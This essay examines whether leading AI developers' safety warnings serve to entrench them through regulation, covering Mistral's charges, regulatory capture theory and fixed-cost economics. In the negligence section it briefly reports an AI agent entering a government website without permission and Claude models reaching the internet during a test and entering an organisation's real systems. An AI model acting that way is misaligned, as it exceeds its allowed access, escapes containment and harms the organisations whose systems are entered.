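# Are AI safety warnings a way for dominant firms to keep out competitors through regulation?

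## What exactly is the accusation?

In September 2026 the French artificial intelligence (AI) company Mistral accused some of its established competitors of using a moment of public alarm about AI to strengthen their hold on the market, and of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors". *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) contrasts this statement with an essay from the same month by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and asked for an antitrust waiver so that the leading developers could work out safety measures together.

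Critics of the large developers have made much the same accusation since at least 2023, that the leading AI companies warn of danger in order to obtain rules that protect their market position. This entrenchment claim conflates three questions: whether the warnings are true, whether the rules would protect the leaders, and whether the companies give the warnings to get that protection. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

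OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. All three are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also trains models and became known for Llama, a family of models that it let others download. Mistral is three years old, and Loeve and colleagues describe it as Europe's best hope for a frontier model of its own. A €3 billion funding round in September 2026 valued it at more than €21 billion, according to 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026). The leading American developers are incumbents, or firms already established in a market, while Mistral is an entrant, a firm trying to enter a market or to grow large enough to challenge the incumbents.

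Much of the dispute concerns how developers distribute their models. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or "weights", until the model performs well. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models. It can also publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot then recall the copies or monitor their use, so rules that depend on such control are harder for open-weight developers to obey. Mistral does both. As of September 2025, the models it released under a free licence were mostly its smaller ones, and it restricted the others to research or paying customers, according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*.

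A compliance cost is what a firm spends or gives up to obey a rule. It includes money for lawyers, testing, paperwork and outside audits, as well as losses that don't appear in the accounts as costs, such as those from releasing a product months late or withholding it from one country. Suppose a law required every developer to carry out safety tests costing €2 million a year. A company with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the tests, while a company with €20 million would spend 10 per cent.

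### The four premises

The entrenchment claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. With their warnings, the leading companies are trying to obtain regulation.
2. The costs of that regulation would weigh more heavily on their rivals than on them.
3. Those costs would weaken the rivals or keep them out of the market.
4. This result is the purpose of the warnings.

Public records can largely settle whether the companies want regulation at all, because they show which bills the companies endorsed, what they told legislators and what their lobbyists asked for. If a company warned of catastrophe in public while its lobbyists worked to stop the laws that address it, or if it wanted only voluntary measures, that would count against the premise that it wants regulation. Amodei's essay is a mixed case, because he accepted the regulatory route but argued that passing laws takes time and that companies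 should therefore set standards among themselves in parallel. But this evidence does little to show whether a company's warnings are sincere, since people who honestly feared a technology would probably want rules for it too.

Whether costs are unequal depends on the particular rule, so testing the premise requires reading the rule and finding out what firms of different sizes pay to comply. A large fixed cost for every firm would support the premise. A threshold of revenue or training computation, below which the rule does not apply, would count against it. Thresholds do not remove the problem altogether, because a successful entrant eventually reaches them. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German start-up Black Forest Labs, told Loeve and colleagues that "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation at or near the frontier.

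A rule can cost small firms proportionally more without changing the market. Showing that it would weaken or shut out rivals requires evidence about the market itself: fewer new firms, less investment in them, products withdrawn and a rising share for the leaders, all compared with a similar market without the rule. The premise fails if new firms keep entering and growing at the old rate. It also looks weak wherever compliance costs little compared with everything else a firm must spend to compete. An economist interviewed in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, doubted that regulatory barriers matter much when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That doubt applies best to firms at the frontier. A company that adapts an existing model for hospitals has no such training run, so compliance can be a larger share of its costs.

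Purpose is the hardest of the four to establish. The best evidence would be internal documents or testimony from people who were present when a company decided what to say. Without these, the company's conduct can help show whether it is sincere, such as whether it gave the same warnings before it had a market position to defend, and whether it supports or resists exemptions for small firms. The most telling conduct would be its choice between two rules that protect the public equally well, only one of which also hurts its rivals. Concern for safety would hardly explain a preference for the rule that hurts them. If a company kept up its warnings when the likely rule would hurt it more than its competitors, that would be good evidence of sincerity.

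### Effect, purpose and truth

Critics often infer a rule's purpose from its effect. They reason that if the leading firms would gain from a rule, they are asking for it in order to gain. This reasoning has a long history in the study of regulation. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* founded much of the field, held that one could infer a regulation's original purpose from its operation and effects. In 1987, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms, and concluded that the rules had become a way to prey on rivals. Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they complied with them, and presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers.

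The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss reject the inference. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they point out that the cotton-dust rules could also have stayed in place because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing any American law, or public support. They write that plausibility "lies quite a distance from proof". Their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describes a case in which the evidence did not support the suspicion. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, the first American broadcasting regulator, declined to expand the broadcast spectrum. This benefited established stations, which wanted no new competitors, and later writers attributed the decision to their quiet influence. But Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination of the history found no evidence of improper influence, and that every major interest group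 had supported the decision, including listeners and manufacturers, who had other reasons to want it.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a developer's researchers become convinced that the next generation of models could help someone build a biological weapon. The company asks for compulsory testing, the legislature agrees, the tests cost each developer the same large sum, and two smaller competitors give up. The first three premises hold, because the company sought regulation, the costs were harder for smaller firms to bear, and rivals left the market. The fourth fails, because the company acted out of fear of a weapon and would have asked for the tests even if they had threatened its own business.

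Motives will often be more mixed than in this example, since the same company may employ a researcher who is afraid of AI and a lobbyist who sees a commercial opportunity. The strict version of the entrenchment claim, that market protection is *the* purpose of the warnings, therefore needs much more evidence than the claim that it is one purpose among several. A workable test for the strict version is whether the warnings would stop if the commercial advantage disappeared.

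A company could warn of a danger for wholly cynical reasons, and the danger could still be real. A lift manufacturer might campaign for compulsory brake inspections solely because a smaller competitor cannot afford them, and lift cables would still sometimes snap. Likewise, all four premises can be true of AI companies while everything those companies say about the risk is also true. Mistral itself acknowledged risks while criticising its competitors. In the fuller version of its statement, carried by AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026), Mistral acknowledged that AI models become powerful when they have tools and some freedom to act, and said that careless use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had already had serious consequences. It then accused its competitors of profiting from the moment.

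A company's motive to exaggerate is still a reason to trust its word less and to rely more on evidence from people with no stake in the outcome. The motive has no bearing on an experiment that outsiders can repeat.

### Three accusations that sound alike

Critics also accuse the same companies of exaggerating danger as a form of advertising. They argue that a product that might threaten humanity must be very powerful, so customers and investors will want a share in it. According to AFP, some in the industry accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking publicity as both prepared to list their shares at valuations near $1 trillion, although OpenAI then postponed its listing over safety concerns. Any publicity benefit would come as soon as people heard the warning, without a law, and a company that wanted only publicity would have good reason to oppose any rule that followed. Critics nevertheless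 often make the two accusations together. In June 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke of a "marketing of fear" and of solidifying monopolies, and franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) presented these as a single charge.

Another complaint is that talk of future catastrophe distracts legislators from harms that AI does now, such as discrimination or intrusive surveillance. Companies would then face only weak rules on the products they already sell. An AI ethics researcher interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a related pattern, in which attention to systems that generate text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. Using regulation to keep out competitors, by contrast, requires strict rules. A company might conceivably want strict rules for future models and weak ones for present products, but anyone who alleges this needs evidence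 for each claim.

Mensch made a different charge in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC on 29 September, calling the American debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) lists recent incidents as context for the remark. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission, and Anthropic had described three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and entered an organisation's real systems. The negligence charge presupposes that AI agents can do damage and that particular companies have failed to contain them, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger is invented. It also supports tighter control of the leading developers, whereas people who make the entrenchment claim usually conclude that governments should regulate less or exempt smaller firms.

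### Regulatory capture in both directions

The entrenchment claim is closest to what academics call regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that serves private interests against the public interest. Wei and colleagues require both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and an influence on policymakers that brings it about. It is therefore not capture when a company lobbies unsuccessfully for a self-serving law, or successfully for a law that benefits the public. Carpenter and Moss also require intent. In their definition, as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016), regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

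Capture can make rules too strict or too weak. In Stigler's classic model, incumbents support demanding requirements, such as a licence to operate, because these keep entrants out. In the opposite case, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, delayed or scrapped to avoid the cost of complying, and the public bears the risk. Moss and Carpenter think industry pressure of this kind is probably now considerably more common in the United States than efforts to expand regulation.

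They also distinguish strong from weak capture. A rule is worth having if its benefits to society exceed its costs by some minimum amount. Capture adds a further loss, and it is strong if that loss makes an otherwise worthwhile rule not worth having, and weak if it does not. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and ordinary costs of 40, and the minimum net benefit is 10. The rule is then still worth having if the loss from capture is no more than 50. An AI safety law could thus give incumbents an undeserved advantage and still do more good than harm, in which case the sensible response would be to remove the advantage and keep the law.

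Wei and colleagues observe that popular debate about AI mostly uses "capture" for the strict, entry-blocking kind, although most of the experts they interviewed worried more about rules that are too weak. This is partly because Stigler's model came first and is memorable. It is probably also because chief executives who ask for regulation make headlines, unlike lobbyists who trim a clause. Companies' interests play a role too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that allege capture, and a firm that wants fewer rules benefits from a definition under which capture always means too many rules.

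The narrow usage hides disagreements among the critics. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, also applied the term "regulatory capture" to Amodei's proposals. According to Loeve and colleagues, he objected that a few large companies would decide for themselves what counts as dangerous, pick their own inspectors and escape competition law. That is largely a complaint about too little public regulation of the leaders. Stricter rules written and enforced by a government would partly address it, but they could worsen the problem Mistral complains about.

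## What has Mistral's Arthur Mensch argued, and what does Mistral stand to gain?

Arthur Mensch was an engineer at Google DeepMind's Paris laboratory before he founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two former Meta engineers. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a committee of France's National Assembly investigating the country's dependence on foreign digital technology. According to the hearing's record, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said working for large American companies had convinced the founders that an oligopoly was forming, and that they started Mistral to counter it. His early arguments against AI regulation, however, had little to do with his competitors' motives.

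### Regulate the use, not the model

In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some legislators wanted the law to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. Mensch objected in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that when someone writes malicious software in the programming language C, governments ban the software and strengthen networks rather than regulate C. He regarded a foundation model as a more abstract tool of the same kind, and saw nothing in the behaviour of such models that called for new law.

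This statement is about where in the supply chain a rule should apply. It contains none of the four premises of the entrenchment claim, and it could be correct even if every leading developer were sincere.

By mid-2024 Mensch had described an alternative in a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *CEO and Co-Founder of Mistral Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers*. According to a summary on the site TubeGraph, he wanted regulators to treat AI as a matter of product safety and to press application makers to show that their products work. Under such a law, a company that sells software for summarising patients' records might have to measure how often a summary leaves out an allergy, and again after each update. An erratic model would make that duty hard to meet, so the company would look for a developer whose model was easier to test and control. Developers would then feel what Mensch called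 a "second order pressure" to improve their models, even if no law addressed them directly.

In the same interview, he called thresholds based on training computation an "ill-directed burden". He added that regulating the technology directly favours large companies, because they can send "an army of lawyers" to regulators and standard-setting bodies. This is a version of the premise about unequal costs, but the advantage he described comes mainly from influencing the details of a rule.

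Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and a co-founder of Mistral, defended the same principle before the committee a day after Mensch. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said that a rule based on training computation applies equally to a model that studies clouds for the weather service and to one in a product for children. He compared AI to a hammer, saying that no law regulates hammers but the law forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the committee's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes, and pointed to the algorithms that choose what people see on online platforms.

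Her reply also applies to the comparison with C. A C program carries out instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas an AI agent chooses many of its own steps towards a goal. Mensch has since acknowledged this difference, telling CNBC in September 2026 that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", as Constantin reports. Agents were rudimentary in 2023, so he may have changed his view as the technology changed. But the claim that nothing in the models' behaviour justifies new rules is much harder to defend now.

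### From misguided belief to bad faith

In a 2024 interview with the *New York Times*, Mensch attributed the talk of AI surpassing humans to a "very religious" fascination among technology executives. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does tasks as well as people or better. The quotation is often dated to February 2025 because *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025) is a reissue of an article from April 2024.

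Calling someone's fear religious is a criticism of their judgement, and it suggests that the fear is sincere. In the same interview, Mensch said it was unsafe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules for AI, but he did not yet say that they were frightening people on purpose.

Mensch said this in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Amodei had recently published an essay on dangers that included biological weapons. Mensch called such warnings "mostly distraction tactics" and "diversions, very deliberately crafted", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (Le Monde, 2026). He said extreme risks were "still science fiction". He argued that the real danger in the near future was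 massive influence on how people think and vote, and that the people talking about extreme risks owned the tools to exert it.

Here the hidden purpose Mensch alleged was distraction, not market protection. His argument even supports regulation, since a government that accepted it would have reason to control how AI assistants treat political questions. Such rules would do Mistral little harm. Mensch told the committee in May that the company's consumer business was not significant, and that editorial questions arise mainly with chatbots for the general public.

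Mensch used the phrase "marketing of fear" at that hearing, a month before the franceinfo interview that made it known. A committee member had asked whether Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws, was as powerful as people said. Mensch answered that such abilities had been rising predictably for six months at every developer, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities that others had credited to Mythos. He was accusing Anthropic of advertising, but if several companies in different countries have models that can find exploitable flaws, the risk is more widespread than Anthropic's publicity implied.

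Elsewhere in the hearing, Mensch argued that regulation strengthens large companies, but he presented this as an accident, commenting that hell is paved with good intentions. Some Europeans hoped that strict rules would protect local start-ups from American competition. Instead, he said, the rules created costs that only solid companies could bear, so Europe ended up importing American services. New rules also set off a contest over how regulators would apply them, which the Americans won because they had far more lobbyists in Brussels.

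In June, Mensch presented the benefit to dominant firms as deliberate rather than accidental. According to franceinfo's summary of the interview, he said OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up. Mistral repeated this entrenchment claim in its statement of 15 September.

In his own post on X a day earlier, Mensch advised companies to keep developing their own AI models and systems, and told them that there would then be no apocalypse for them, AFP reported. He was answering the calls for a slowdown, but also advising potential customers to keep buying what Mistral sells. By 29 September he had moved on to the charge of negligence, which assumes that the danger is real.

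He and his company have conceded a good deal about that danger. Mistral told AFP that to run AI safely, a company needs suitable computing infrastructure, oversight mechanisms and a strict separation of access rights. Mensch told CNBC that agents need monitoring and that Mistral supplies its customers with systems for it. At the May hearing he said that security mattered greatly once models could take irreversible actions, such as running code or operating a supply chain. He and Amodei therefore agree that agents can cause harm, but disagree about the risk of catastrophe and about who should be responsible for preventing harm.

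### What the existing rules cost Mistral

The best evidence of regulation's burden on Mistral comes from its own founders, and it suggests that the burden is small. After describing overlapping European laws on data protection, copyright and AI, Mensch told the committee that the company's compliance team had five people. He found the work tiresome but manageable, because Mistral was large enough to absorb the expense. The company then had 1,000 employees, so the team made up about 0.5 per cent of its staff. It planned to spend €1 billion on research and development that year.

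The AI Act also places extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. O told the committee that this was "not a problem" for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, but that it was different for small firms starting out in AI. According to the summary of his podcast interview, Mensch also said the thresholds were manageable for Mistral, which already carried out evaluations and wrote documentation.

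The figure of five salaries excludes what a company loses by delaying or withdrawing a product, and Mensch gave the committee no estimate of that loss. He was also talking about European rules, while his accusations in June and September were about what American companies were asking for. Even so, his testimony makes it hard to present Mistral as a victim of the rules that now exist.

Both founders said that the real victims were people who had not yet started a company. A ten-person start-up that hired one compliance specialist would devote 10 per cent of its staff to compliance, twenty times Mistral's share. Mensch said that an entrepreneur who looks at the European rules will be afraid and want to leave for the United States. Chatelain remarked that the Act had not kept Mistral from developing very well. O answered that Mistral was older than the Act, and that the better question was whether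 anyone could have founded it afterwards.

That is the right question, but O and Mensch had little evidence on it. Chatelain pointed out that people were still founding AI start-ups in France every day. When she asked O which articles of the Act caused trouble, he could not remember. Both men thought European companies faced bigger obstacles than AI law. For O the main one was money. For Mensch it was the lack of a single European market, which forces a growing company to learn new rules on employment, tax and share options in each country. In October 2026 Mensch claimed that Mistral would catch up with the American leaders within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). If he is right, existing regulation has not stopped Mistral from competing with them.

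### What Mistral stands to gain

Mistral has commercial reasons to oppose rules on models and to play down extreme risks. Hogg suggested in 2024 that Mensch's wish for light regulation in Europe might partly explain why he dismissed the more worrying forecasts. His claims should therefore get the same scrutiny for self-interest that critics apply to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mistral's open-weight models are part of its competitive strategy. Mensch told the committee that giving models away was a technique for decentralising the market and displacing established players. Mistral earns money by hosting models, selling a platform for agents and building applications with its customers. Fortune (2025) recounts that after Mistral's 2024 partnership with Microsoft, critics accused it of abandoning its principles because it had released several closed models on Microsoft's cloud service. Mensch insists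 that the company remains committed to open source. In July 2026 he warned businesses that the providers of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observed that this pitch "ends at Mistral's door".

The other part of its business depends on sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without relying on a foreign supplier. At the time of the May hearing, Mistral earned about 75 per cent of its revenue in Europe, including about 30 per cent in France. Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies provided 20 per cent of its software revenue. The French state holds an indirect stake in the company, which is preparing to list its shares, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026).

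In June 2026 Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks. Mistral's new marketing chief thanked Anthropic and the American government for showing why Mistral was in "such an interesting position", The Next Web reported. At about the same time, Mensch admitted that his company did not yet have the best language models. Mistral therefore has more to offer customers who fear losing access than those who want the most capable model. It benefits more from public debate about dependence on American models than about which models are too dangerous to release.

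Mistral also has a commercial interest in its proposal to regulate applications, which would move duties from companies that train models, such as Mistral, to companies that use them. Many of these are large corporations, but others are start-ups far smaller than Mistral, and some of those start-ups would face the same fixed costs that Mensch says deter founders. Mistral also builds applications, so it would bear part of the burden, but it could recover some of the cost by selling monitoring tools to other companies. Mensch told the committee that he would accept strong obligations for companies whose number of users makes them especially important. That criterion would also suit Mistral, because it sells mainly to businesses and governments, while ChatGPT is used by a vast number of people.

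O's career shows how close Mistral has been to the French state. He was secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024, a period that included the last months of the negotiations on the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that foundation models should be subject to codes of conduct instead of binding duties, a position close to Mensch's. O confirmed to the committee that Mistral had expressed scepticism about regulating the technology itself. This shows that Mistral had access to the government and that their positions were similar, but not that Mistral persuaded the government, which had its own reasons to want a French AI company to succeed.

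When Chatelain asked O whether his position had changed when he moved from government to business, he said it had not changed one iota. His general complaint that Europe is too afraid of innovation may well predate his shares. But by his own account, the provisions he objected to entered the negotiations in September 2023, when he was already working for Mistral, so he has no earlier record on them to show his independence. Better evidence of his sincerity comes from his comments on the Act's duties for high-risk uses. O now runs a company that makes AI products for education, and he told the committee that he regretted the postponement of these duties, especially for uses involving children, even though they were bad for his business.

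Mistral's own conduct is less consistent with the principle of regulating uses. In July 2025 Mensch and the heads of more than forty other European companies signed an open letter asking the European Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years, both for high-risk applications and for general-purpose models. Someone who thinks the law should regulate applications might be expected to let the rules for high-risk applications go ahead. The signatories argued, reasonably, that companies needed clearer and simpler rules first, but the pause would have delayed both sets of rules. In the same month Mistral agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. This fits the evidence that it could afford to comply.

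Mistral also asks for rules that would help it against its rivals. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, its director of public affairs, told the committee that a "sovereign" cloud service should be free of foreign control and that its data should never come under American jurisdiction. She also supported a European preference in public purchasing, as an imperfect way to create opportunities for European companies. Mensch warned that it would be too late unless Europe invested hundreds of billions within two years, and that France risked becoming a "vassal state". In October he said Europe would get the "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

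The four premises fit this campaign fairly well. Mistral warns of a danger and asks for government action that would take public contracts away from its American competitors and weaken them in the European market. Anyone who infers the purpose of Anthropic's warnings from how Anthropic would benefit should conclude the same about Mistral's. Yet Washington did cut off access to Anthropic's models, and the risk of dependence is just as real even though Mistral profits from it. In Mistral's favour, it says openly that it wants European companies to gain, whereas the entrenchment claim is about a commercial aim concealed behind a public one.

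### How far the argument holds

Mensch's case is most convincing without the suggestion that the danger is imaginary. The argument would then be that careless use of agents is already causing harm, and that the companies deploying them should be held responsible. On this view, the leading developers prefer to discuss future catastrophe, which directs legislators towards rules on training models. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules and have the lobbyists to influence the details. A new startup lacks both the money and the lobbyists, so the rules protect the leaders even if nobody intended that.

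His admission that Mistral can bear the costs makes this version more credible. Although Mistral is a newcomer compared with OpenAI, it is established compared with a French start-up founded this year, so rules that frighten off new founders would spare it some competition at home. It has opposed them anyway. Mistral may still be acting in its own interest, since it may expect to lose more to the Americans than it would gain from a shortage of start-ups, but his testimony about the burden on founders is not simply a plea for his own company.

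Mensch's argument works only if rules on applications would protect the public about as well as rules on models, and the incidents behind the negligence charge suggest they would not. A duty on companies that sell AI applications would not have covered the test in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems, because the developer was running the models itself. It would also do little about a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and uses it privately, since no one is selling a product that a regulator could inspect. In such cases, Mensch's comparison with C relies on a ban on malicious software, which the authorities can enforce only against people they can find. If some developers have been as negligent as he says, the natural remedy is to impose duties on developers, which he argued against in 2023.

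Mensch's allegation about the companies' motives has the least support. In these statements he cites no document and reports nothing that executives said about regulation and competitors, although he once worked at Google DeepMind and could in principle have heard such remarks. He told the committee that his experience at large companies had shown him an oligopoly in the making, which is an observation about the market. He infers the companies' motives from what they stand to gain, and his critics can use the same inference against Mistral.

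## How can a costly rule help a company that has to obey it?

The entrenchment claim is right only if the leading AI companies would profit from rules that cost them money. They could if the rules also held back their competitors, because a company's profit depends on how much competition it faces as well as its expenses. Economists have studied this effect for half a century, mostly in older industries such as trucking, oil and banking.

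### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry with enough influence can use the government's coercive power to obtain subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or official support for fixed prices.

Stigler used the American quotas on imported oil to explain why companies often prefer limits on competitors to money. The quotas cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, and he reckoned that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. But anyone who opened a refinery could have claimed a share of a cash subsidy, so newcomers would have used up the benefit. He concluded that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

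He argues that voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. The oil quotas cost each American about $25 a year, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile. The refiners had far more at stake, so they had good reason to pay for lobbying and support friendly politicians.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate road carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though trucks were carrying far more freight. He also examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were new competitors to the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the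 trains. Across the country, limits were tighter where railways relied on short hauls, the business they were losing to trucks. But limits were also tighter where roads were poor, which would be expected if states were simply protecting their roads. His test of occupational licensing gave weaker results, and more than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

He also described limits on what an industry can get from regulation, one of which is that politicians give small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Exempting small AI developers from a safety law follows the same pattern, which weakens the claim that such laws entrench dominant firms.

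Later writers have kept the idea but softened it. An article in ProMarket, published fifty years after Stigler's, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his argument. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute reading, in which even a rule that improves health or safety on balance can weaken competition. American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its costs led many small banks to close or sell.

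### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler wrote mostly about direct barriers, such as licences and quotas. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can gain from the less drastic method of raising its competitors' costs.

They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The large firm loses more money than its rivals because it sells more, and it can only hope to recover the money later. A rival whose costs have risen cuts its output at once, so the dominant firm can raise its price or sell more right away, even if the rival never leaves the market.

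A costly rule helps the dominant firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose a labelling rule adds €6 to the cost of each unit for the small firms, but only €1 for the dominant firm. The small firms produce less, and the price goes up by €4. The dominant firm then earns €3 more on every unit, even if it sells no more than before. How far the price rises depends mainly on whether customers will pay more. If they would rather stop buying, the price hardly moves and the dominant firm earns almost €1 less on every unit.

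A compulsory product standard is well suited to helping a market leader, since it may cost the leader almost nothing if its product already complies. An AI company that tests its models in a certain way could gain from a law that made everyone use the same tests. It could also propose that law because it believes in the tests, which it chose for itself.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Legislators can hardly pass a law whose stated purpose is to make a company's competitors less efficient. The economist Bruce Yandle explained how a law with that effect can still win support. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the American government in the 1970s, he expected businesses to side with him against wasteful rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get those rules removed.

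Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists make the public, moral case for these laws. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they make more money when their legal competitors are closed. Yandle thought such alliances succeed best when the "solution" to a serious public concern also moves money from one group to another.

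The R Street Institute, a think tank, has applied the theory to AI, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The leading developers would then be the bootleggers. But the entrenchment claim goes further than Yandle did, because it puts the companies in both roles, warning about the danger and profiting from the rules. In Yandle's account the Baptists are sincere, and a developer interested only in profit could stay quiet and leave the campaigning to people like them.

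Yandle also warned that rules that protect a company can later hold it back. Regulation had long sheltered the telephone company AT&T, but new technology created better opportunities in markets that the same regulation barred it from. An AI developer that obtained rules to suit its present methods would run a similar risk if those methods changed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

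The comparison with AI is also imperfect because bootleggers do not obey the Sunday law. The dominant firm in the labelling example does obey the rule, but pays less per unit than its competitors. A company may also gain from a rule that costs it as much as it costs its competitors, or more.

### A worked example

The explanation lies in fixed costs, which a firm must pay to operate at all and which stay the same however much it sells. Consider a market with one incumbent and one possible entrant:

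- Alone in the market, the incumbent earns a profit of 100.
- If the two compete, each earns 40.
- The entrant must also spend 30 to get started.

All amounts cover the same period. Without regulation, the entrant makes 10 (40 minus 30), so it enters. The incumbent's profit then drops from 100 to 40.

Now a legislature introduces a safety rule that costs each active firm a fixed amount, F. The entrant's profit becomes 10 minus F, so it stays out if F is more than 10. The incumbent then has the market to itself and earns 100 minus F, which is more than the 40 it would earn without the rule, as long as F is less than 60. The incumbent therefore gains from the rule when F is between 10 and 60.

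| Rule | Entrant's profit if it enters | Does it enter? | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes | 40 |
| Both pay 5 | 5 | Yes | 35 |
| Both pay 15 | −5 | No | 85 |
| Both pay 70 | −60 | No | 30 |
| Incumbent pays 15, entrant exempt | 10 | Yes | 25 |

At F = 15, the incumbent pays 15 and ends up 45 better off. If the legislature exempts the entrant, the incumbent still pays 15, but the entrant comes in and the incumbent's profit is 25. A company that wanted the rule for protection would therefore strongly oppose the exemption. A rule that costs each firm only 5 also hurts the incumbent, because 5 is too little to keep the entrant out.

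Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, proved a general version of this result. To keep out its only rival, an incumbent would pay at most the difference between its profit alone and its profit with competition, which is 60 here. The incumbent can gain even if its own costs rise by more than the rival's. If the rule cost the incumbent 35 and the entrant 11, the entrant would still stay out, and the incumbent would earn 65 instead of 40. If a rule instead adds a cost to each unit sold, a firm usually gains only if its rivals' costs rise by more than its own.

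When F is between 40 and 60, the incumbent would lose money if the entrant came in anyway, so the entrant might hope that the incumbent would then leave. Hviid and Olczak reply that a company planning to leave would never have lobbied for the rule, so the entrant can infer from the lobbying that the incumbent means to stay.

Officials can't assume that a company is acting out of public spirit just because it seems to argue against its own interest. AI companies' support for expensive rules likewise doesn't prove that they are sincere or that they are acting in bad faith.

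### When the result fails or reverses

The example depends on several conditions, and AI rules will not always meet them.

For the rule to help an incumbent, its cost must be largely fixed. Writing a safety plan or testing a model before release costs roughly the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million will use it, but monitoring how customers use the model costs more as their number grows. Suppose the rule took 15 per cent of each firm's profit instead of a fixed 15. An incumbent alone in the market would still pay 15, but the entrant would pay only 6. The entrant would make a profit of 4, so it would enter, and the incumbent would be left with 34, less than without the rule. A proportional cost can still block entry if it is high enough, in this example above 25 per cent.

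Liability for damage can reverse the result more decisively. If developers must compensate people whom their models harm, the developer with the most users can expect the most claims, and injured people have more reason to sue a company that can pay. When nearly all the cost falls on the incumbent, the outcome is close to the last row of the table. The law professor Gregory Dickinson opposes AI-specific laws partly because he expects large technology companies to shape them. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he proposes relying instead on general legal principles, including compensation for harm. That fits the economics, unless the law also makes every developer buy insurance with a high minimum premium, which is another fixed cost.

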